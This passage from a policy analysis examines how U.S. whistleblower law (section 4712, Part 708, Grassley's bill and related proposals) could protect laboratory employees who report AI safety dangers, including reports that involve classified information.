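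That reply does not fully deal with employees whose job is to report problems. Ganz and Koch want the law to protect "duty speech", meaning reports made as part of an employee's normal work, because employers could otherwise say that a safety researcher was merely doing her job. They are right, and any of the four changes should expressly protect such speech, since Martin's ruling on the point in Pack's case covers only Part 708.

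They also recommend presuming that any dismissal or discipline within 90 days of a report is retaliation. The two proposals work badly together. An evaluator who files a report every week would always be within 90 days of her last one, so the law would presume that even a penalty for falsifying her timesheets was retaliation. The laboratory could try to rebut the presumption, but managers might still stop criticising poor work.

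Legislators could protect reports that employees make as part of their jobs and leave out the presumption. Under section 4712, an employee can already use suspicious timing to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, if the manager who dismissed her knew about the report.

### Exposing secret information

Bullock and Arnold support Grassley's bill but warn that a law that was too broad might let disgruntled employees steal technical secrets and hand them to competitors. They think the bill avoids this because it protects reports about dangers only if they go to appropriate officials or people inside the company. None of the four changes would add recipients to the lists in section 4712 and Part 708.

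Classified information is a harder problem at a weapons laboratory. If Congress added national security to the danger test, more employees would want to report matters that they cannot legally describe to most people. The test requires a specific report, but secrecy rules require employees to leave out the details that would make it specific. The evaluator could not safely name the weapon designs in an unclassified e-mail, and the laboratory might then argue that her e-mail was too vague to be protected.

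One more sentence would largely solve this:

> An unclassified statement that such a danger exists is a protected disclosure if it comes with an offer to give the details through an approved channel and those details would support the statement.

The sentence would leave the rules on classified information unchanged and give employees a reason to use a secure channel instead of guessing what they may write. Whoever receives the report would still need to understand the details. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving AI reports have ready access to technical experts. An investigator who has a security clearance but cannot understand a model's logs might dismiss the evaluator's 14 runs as a software fault.

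### Who could act first

Congress has several AI whistleblower proposals before it, but none is an obvious way to change contractor law. Legal 500 notes that Grassley's bill is self-contained and would not amend the Whistleblower Protection Act. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Lau and colleagues reported that members of both parties were still pressing in November for additions to that bill on chip exports, but it is unclear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment.

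Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft released in June, also has a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft was later split into 11 bills, and it is unclear which of them, if any, contains that section. Obernolte told Saxena in September that the bills could be recombined for a House vote in December.

The Energy Department could act without waiting for any of this, but its pending proposal would instead allow Part 708 to expire, along with any AI wording the department had added to it. AI safety duties in a separate regulation could still be useful, because an evaluator who reported a breach of them could rely on section 4712's illegality test as long as that regulation survived.
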